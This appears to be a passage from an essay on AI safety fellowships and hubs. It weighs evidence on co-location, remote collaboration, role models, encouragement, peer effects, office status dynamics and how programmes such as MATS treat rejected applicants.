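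Researchers were influenced most by work from their own institution, but less if it came from their own department. Sharing an institution made the most difference for work unlike their own. In the statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a higher influence rating by 8.6 if two papers had nothing in common, and by about 2.8 if their content was nearly identical.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of place. Researchers may be generous to people they know, and they may cite a colleague from a distant field only when the colleague's work mattered to them. The survey also asked only about papers they had cited, so it missed campus talks that led nowhere.

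Duede and colleagues present their results as a reply to a Harvard scholar of the workplace who had called productive chance encounters "more fairy tale than reality". The reply is only partly convincing, because their survey linked influence to knowing an author personally, hearing a presentation or getting a recommendation from a colleague, all of which organisers can arrange. The survey therefore supports a good seminar series at least as well as it supports chance meetings.

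### Remote teams and breakthrough ideas

Fellowships aim to produce original research, and the best-known study of distance and originality supports working in the same place. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing its sources, as if it had replaced them. For a smaller set of papers, they also used authors' statements about who did what.

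| | Authors together | Authors apart |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that were disruptive | 28% | 22% |
| The same, after adjusting for field, team size and other differences | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Chance that the same scientist helped conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| Chance that two authors with equal citations both did | 34% | 33% |
| Chance that two authors with very unequal citations both did | 34% | 23% |

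After the adjustments, the gap in disruptive papers is less than one percentage point, and two other studies give reasons to doubt even that.

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared papers by the same group of authors before and after one of them moved to another institution. After the move, the groups were on average 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, from a base of about 10 per cent. This penalty appeared only before 2010. There was no clear difference across the 2010s as a whole, and after 2015 the separated teams did slightly better. The penalty was also smaller in countries with more broadband connections, which suggests that better technology for remote collaboration helped. Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period, so the two studies' results conflict for recent years, although Frey worked on both.

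The disruption measure is biased against papers with many references. A paper that cites fifty earlier works will look less disruptive than an equally original one that cites five, because anyone who later cites it is much more likely to cite one of its sources as well. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) corrected for this in about 60 million publications and reversed a well-known finding that small teams are more disruptive. They did not test distance. But Lin and colleagues do not list the number of references among what they adjusted for, so if remote teams cite more, that could account for some or all of the remaining gap. However, Lin and colleagues got similar results when they counted papers that introduced new scientific terms, a measure that doesn't depend on citations.

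The figures on who conceives the research are also free of this problem, and they are more directly relevant to fellowships. In teams that worked in the same place, a little-known author and a famous one were as likely to plan the research together as two equals were. In remote teams, junior people more often carried out other people's plans. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) quotes the sociologist James Evans, one of Duede's co-authors, on the "huge premium that comes with creativity on site", but adds that the cause is unclear.

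Distance may not be the cause. Many of the unequal pairs at one site are students and their supervisors, who would plan research together anyway. A scientist may also join a distant team because it needs someone to run a particular analysis. A remote fellowship could avoid the problem by having fellows write their own research plans and defend them to the mentor.

### Who should sit near whom

Engineers learned from people on their own team, while start-ups and labs learned most from people unlike themselves. These findings are compatible, because feedback on a draft has to come from someone who understands the project, whereas an unfamiliar method usually comes from outside it. An office could seat each mentor's fellows together, next to a group working on a different subject, and have both groups share a kitchen. The start-ups' funding results suggest that the neighbours shouldn't be too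 different. A fellow studying the internals of AI models might learn more from people who test those models for dangerous abilities than from people who draft legislation.

Seating alone won't get the groups talking, since the start-ups that differed most tended not to go to lunch together. A regular shared meal or a 90-minute session where fellows explain their projects to another group would cost very little and wouldn't rely on people seeking out strangers.

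Having the whole team in the office together matters more than how many days each person comes in. If a mentor lives in another city, four fellows who share an office in Berkeley may end up holding all their project meetings by video. The fellows could also meet in person without the mentor, and the mentor could visit at the start, when the group is choosing its questions. If the mentor is local, everyone could come in on the same two days each week. That would give fellows about as much contact as the engineers had when their code improved, and leave the mentor three days for their own research.

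Nobody has tested any of this on AI safety fellows, but a programme could do so by assigning desks at random and later checking which fellows worked together or cited each other. If MATS split each cohort of 120 evenly between Berkeley and London, its three cohorts a year would include about 10,600 pairs of fellows in the same city, almost as many as the 10,840 pairs of firms in the start-up study.

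## What a visible community does to motivation

Sitting near colleagues gets newcomers more advice, and it may also change how hard they work and what they think they could achieve. People who now work in AI safety often mention these effects when they describe how they started. Their accounts suggest four ways a community could motivate a newcomer. Newcomers may see that a career in the field exists, hear from someone they respect that they are good enough for it, want the esteem of their peers, or feel they have to live up to an invitation that was obviously expensive.

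The evidence on how a visible community affects motivation is very uneven. In randomised experiments, meeting people who work in a field has changed what students chose to study, and encouragement has made people more likely to apply for things, though none of these experiments involved AI safety. Cashiers and tea pickers work slightly harder alongside productive colleagues, but only the cashiers seem to do so because they want their colleagues' good opinion. The only evidence for the effect of an expensive invitation is people's recollections.

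### Seeing that the career exists

As a student, Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was weird and vague. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says a careers call with 80,000 Hours helped by putting him in touch with people doing the work. He already knew some of them but had never thought to ask them. After his degree he nearly took a job at a trading firm, then spent a year on three AI safety internships instead. He doesn't think his research at the first two achieved much, but his time at DeepMind gave him the sense that "this is a career path".

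Nanda lacked a concrete picture of the job and got part of it from a phone call. A hub may help more people at once form such a picture, but it isn't the only way to get one.

The best evidence that a glimpse of a job can change people's plans comes from a study in French schools. In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) studied one-hour visits by women scientists in 98 schools around Paris, with 19,451 pupils. A random half of the classes got a visit. The visits raised the share of final-year girls who went on to selective courses in science, technology, engineering or mathematics by 3.1 percentage points, from 11 per cent, and the effect was concentrated among those already good at mathematics. The visits had no detectable effect on how much pupils liked science or how well they did in exams, but they improved pupils'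 opinion of scientific jobs, including the pay and the chance of combining them with a family.

Some of the 56 visitors were much more persuasive than others, and the best made scientific careers look attractive without dwelling on how few women had them. Scientists employed by L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme and helped pay for the study, influenced girls' choices more than PhD students and postdocs did. The L'Oréal staff had volunteered, while the young researchers took part as a condition of their fellowships, so enthusiasm may explain some of the difference. Still, a student group inviting a speaker might do better with someone in a settled job than with a current fellow.

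Porter and Serra, in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, found a larger effect at a university in Texas. Two alumnae, chosen by two students partly for their charisma, each gave a 15-minute talk to four of the ten introductory economics classes. The talks raised the share of women who majored in economics by 8 percentage points, from 9 per cent, and had no effect on men. But the four classes contained only about 130 women, so 8 points is roughly ten people. The visited classes also differed from the others, so Porter and Serra had to correct for this using the previous year's students. They concluded that the talks worked by inspiring women, since learning more about the jobs did not explain the effect.

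Seeing a career can also put people off it. The largest of these experiments covered 29,243 final-year pupils in 813 schools in Ecuador. David McKenzie, one of the researchers, describes it in the World Bank's *What happened when we showed almost 30,000 youth more than one type*. Pupils in a randomly chosen half of the schools watched two half-hour videos of interviews with young scientists and entrepreneurs. Afterwards, the share of girls who chose a science or technology degree fell by 2.2 percentage points, and the share of boys by 3.4. The 110 students whom the researchers asked to rate the videos found the scientists weirder and less passionate than the entrepreneurs, and the scientists' work more demanding.

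Martini and Urueña (2025), in *Can Role Models Influence Female Students’ Decision to Participate*, found that a video of a female role model made pupils more likely to apply for a job and better at a task they did afterwards, so video itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The Ecuadorian team chose to show the difficulties of each career as well as its attractions, as one member explains in *Role models at scale*. Some of the pupils who turned away from science may have been right to do so. An AI safety group that shows newcomers what the work is really like may also lose some of them, and it would be a mistake to count every loss as a failure.

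Most of these encounters lasted an hour or less. In an experiment closer to a fellowship, researchers randomly assigned business students to teams that worked with either a male or a female entrepreneur, then tracked their careers for six years. SSES's *The Role Model Effect Is Real* reports that women who worked with a female founder were 10 per cent more likely to go into young firms than women who worked with a man. This shows the benefit of having a mentor of the same sex rather than of having a mentor at all.

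Very successful role models may motivate people more than modestly successful ones. In a trial in five Chinese middle schools, Di (2024, *Inspirational or Demotivational*) found that pupils who encountered higher achievers improved their test scores by 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations two months later. But Di warns that such role models can discourage people who then miss their own goals, which could be a problem for fellowships because most applicants don't get one.

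### Hearing that one is good enough

Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says students in Harvard's AI safety group kept reminding him to apply for things, and "it really felt like they believed in me." He thinks their encouragement made him much more likely to attend a bootcamp that introduced him to people at Constellation.

Marius Hobbhahn got similar encouragement from a grant, which let him do safety research alongside his PhD. It settled his worries about money and a stable career, and it meant somebody thought he was "good enough to bet some money on". He got the money and the encouragement together, so we can't tell from his account which mattered more.

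A commenter on Bergal's post proposed that a funder choose people it wanted to see start field-building projects and promise them an income if they failed and couldn't find another decent job. The funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected that most would soon find work and hardly anyone would need the money for long. If so, the scheme would work mainly by making people less afraid to try.

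In one experiment, two encouraging emails more than doubled the share of graduate students who applied to a conference. In 2014 Unkovic, Sen and Quinn, in *Does Encouragement Matter in Improving Gender Imbalances in Technical Fields?*, randomly chose half of 3,945 political science students to receive emails encouraging them to apply to a statistics conference. The president of the society that hosted it wrote from a personal account and used each student's first name. Of the students chosen to receive the emails, 95 (4.8 per cent) applied, compared with 42 (2.1 per cent) of the others.

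Women's applications rose from 15 without an email to 41 with one, but the organisers accepted a smaller share of the emailed women, probably because fewer of them had asked a professor for a supporting letter. The difference in acceptance rates is uncertain because one group had only 15 women, but it suggests that people who encourage others to apply should also tell them what a strong application needs. The emails also told students about the conference and went to both good and bad statisticians, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being told you are good enough.

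American pupils who do well enough in a practice test for university entrance can be told in their score report that they could probably pass an Advanced Placement course, which is taught at university level. Education Week (2017) reports that, in a study in Oakland, California, pupils who got this encouraging message were 49 percentage points more likely to sign up for such a course the following year than pupils with the same score who didn't.

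That is a very large effect for a short note, but Mathematica's *Small Changes Make a Big Difference* reports that it appeared only among the roughly 400 pupils who also took part in the study's survey. Perhaps the survey made pupils think about a note they would otherwise have ignored. If so, a kind sentence in a letter may achieve little unless somebody follows it up, as Wu's friends did.

### Wanting the esteem of peers

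Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, joined a reading group run by the same Harvard students and made most of his close friends there. He says he probably needed to be around smart people who planned careers in AI safety to consider one seriously. He imagines that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

Kaufman doesn't say that he wanted to impress these friends. He may have enjoyed their company, or reasoned that if so many clever people were worried, he should look into it. The same influences could draw someone into a field that wasn't worth their career, so his account is evidence that friends can change people's plans, but it doesn't show that the new plans are better.

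The effect of colleagues on effort is easier to measure in simpler jobs. *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2009) used scanner records from a supermarket chain, where the way cashiers' shifts overlapped had little to do with how fast anyone was working. When a cashier's colleagues were 10 per cent more productive, the cashier worked 1.7 per cent harder. Most of the gain came from slow workers. Cashiers sped up when fast colleagues could see them, but not when they could see fast colleagues who had their backs turned. This suggests that they cared what colleagues thought of them, with good reason, since a slow cashier leaves more customers for everyone else.

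Researchers in a hub mostly have separate projects, so a closer comparison may be a tea estate in Malawi, where each worker earns a fixed amount per kilogram picked. Brune, Chyn and Kerwin (*Peers and Motivation at Work*, 2019) randomly assigned about 1,000 pickers to plots. When the pickers nearby were 10 per cent more able, a worker picked 0.3 per cent more, less than a fifth of the effect among cashiers. The effect was clear only for women. Working next to a friend made no detectable difference.

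When Brune and colleagues later asked workers whom they would like to work beside, 71 per cent chose a fast picker, and 83 per cent of those said that fast pickers motivated them. People who felt ashamed next to faster workers would probably have chosen slower ones.

Suppose that a hub surrounds a fellow with people who are 50 per cent more productive than their usual colleagues, and that the effect on the fellow's effort grows in proportion. The fellow would work 1.5 per cent harder if they responded like the tea pickers and 8.5 per cent harder if they responded like the cashiers. A researcher on Astra's terms has to become about 13 per cent more productive to cover the extra cost of a hub, so harder work alone probably wouldn't be enough. Research output also depends less directly on effort than tea picking does.

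Evidence from science suggests that any such benefit goes mostly to beginners. *Peer Effects in Science* studied university departments after the Nazi government dismissed some of their science professors. The quality of local colleagues did not affect the remaining professors' productivity, but it mattered a great deal for PhD students. Students who lost good professors also lost teaching and introductions, so motivation may explain little of the effect on them. Still, the result for professors is a reason to doubt that brilliant colleagues make established researchers try harder.

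### An invitation to live up to

Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, attended a 2022 workshop on AI risk called Icecone. He found the amount the organisers spent on each guest "kind of absurd", and took it as a costly signal that it was worthwhile for him in particular to think about AI risk. After that, he felt he should do something about it with his life. A call with the philosopher William MacAskill had affected him similarly, because he assumed that MacAskill would not otherwise have given him the time.

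Expensive hospitality is good evidence that hosts think highly of their guests only if they choose them carefully and would miss the money. Grants were unusually plentiful in early 2022, so a lavish workshop may have been weaker evidence of a guest's promise than it seemed. The spending also shows only that the hosts believe AI is dangerous, not that they are right. Floyd left convinced that the problem was serious but less convinced by theoretical work on alignment, so he had not accepted everything he heard.

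None of the experiments above tests this mechanism. Ryan Kidd, who attended the same workshop, says it empowered him to expand MATS, but he also met leading experts and funders there. An organiser could test the idea cheaply by telling a random half of the guests what their place had cost and checking a year later what each group was doing. Some guests might feel obliged rather than inspired, a risk Lightcone had in mind when it began charging for its campus.

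### Status in a shared office

People who want a community's esteem also worry about losing it. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Oliver Habryka wrote that inner circles in the Bay Area had become much worse as Lightcone and Constellation brought in more money and status. He was better informed than most people, yet he worried about missing some important event or group. He feared that by opening the offices he had strengthened a social hierarchy that had little to do with what he cared about. He also felt somewhat threatened as people in the field began to expect anyone who wanted to contribute to have advanced knowledge of machine learning.

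Such worries can make people work harder at getting invited rather than at research. Besides the newcomers who seemed to be working out how to get rewarded, Ben Pace remembered someone at a conference who listed "Biorisk" as an area of expertise after less than a year in the community and whose background was in another field. Pace thought people in alignment were quick to treat anyone who showed intelligent thought as a great researcher for newcomers to learn from, though by his count fewer than a dozen people had produced really great work. If sounding like an expert is enough to win esteem, newcomers who want esteem will learn to do it.

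Pace was also disappointed by how little members invested in one another. He had hoped they would see each other as people who could change the course of history. He looked for songs, stories and in-jokes as signs that they cared about the place, but soon decided that nobody would commit to it that fully. Few new projects came out of collaborations between people who hadn't already known each other for a long time, though he named some exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and a few teams working on the same theory of alignment.

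These are two managers' impressions, and Pace may have judged too soon. The offices had been open for 17 months when he wrote, whereas labs in Paris that moved into the same building took at least two years to start publishing together more often. Pace thought part of the trouble was that an office leaves out people's social lives, which fits Kaufman's account of a student group that gave him most of his close friends. Programmes that house fellows together, as MATS does, may therefore do better than an office where people only work.

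### The people programmes turn away

In summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and left more than 2,000 applicants without one, or about 16 for each offer. If an offer raised someone's chance of a career in the field by 10 percentage points and each rejection lowered that chance by 0.6 points, the two effects would roughly cancel out. Losing an applicant would usually matter less than gaining a fellow, because the people MATS turns away are weaker on average, but a small effect on so many people could still be important.

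Nobody seems to have measured how rejection from an AI safety fellowship affects people's morale. In the Dutch grant study, applicants who narrowly missed a grant applied for the next one less often than those who narrowly won, but this may be because they thought their chances were worse rather than because they were discouraged.

In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an applicant rejected by every programme could not tell whether the problem was their experience or their approach. One reader replied that they advised decision-makers at major technology companies on AI safety, yet had been turned down for every fellowship they had applied for in at least five years. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got into MATS after rejections from Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of the nine MATS streams they had applied to. A contributor to *Rejection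 thread stories and tips* spent nearly all their free time for a month on work tests for Open Philanthropy and came out of the interview feeling like "a total idiot". People who gave up after a rejection are less likely to write about it, so these stories probably make persistence look more common than it is.

Applying can also help applicants who are rejected. Kidd counts his unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, among the main influences on his path, because it introduced him to ideas he later used at MATS.

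Some organisers try to make rejections more useful. A commenter on Bergal's post said that Kairos had worded its emails to steer some people towards work that suited them better and to encourage those who might read too much into a rejection. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* reprints a letter in which the Lisbon AI Safety Hub suggests what to study next, invites the applicant to its meetups and asks them to apply again. An earlier collection of letters, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, argues that every organisation should at least help the people it rejects improve or find another route.

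Others want more frankness. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* says the usual rejection email placates candidates and hides the reason for the decision, so they don't know what to improve. It proposes that programmes write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they can't take, which would also save other programmes from reassessing the same people. *Tell people as early as possible it’s not going to work out*, a Lightcone memo published in 2025, advises telling people promptly if they are a poor fit for a community, because delay damages trust.

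Programmes can be both kind and frank with rejected applicants, but only about what they know. MATS can't reliably rank its best applicants, so it could honestly tell someone rejected at the last stage that the decision was close. Saying the same to someone rejected at the first stage would mislead them, since they may need a year of study or a different career.

MATS could test the wording by randomly sending each rejected applicant one of two versions of its letter. If about 1,000 people received each version and a quarter of them reapplied, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points. More applications alone would not show that a letter worked, since the emails about the statistics conference also drew in women whose applications had less support. MATS would also have to check how many people in each group later won a place or found work in the field.
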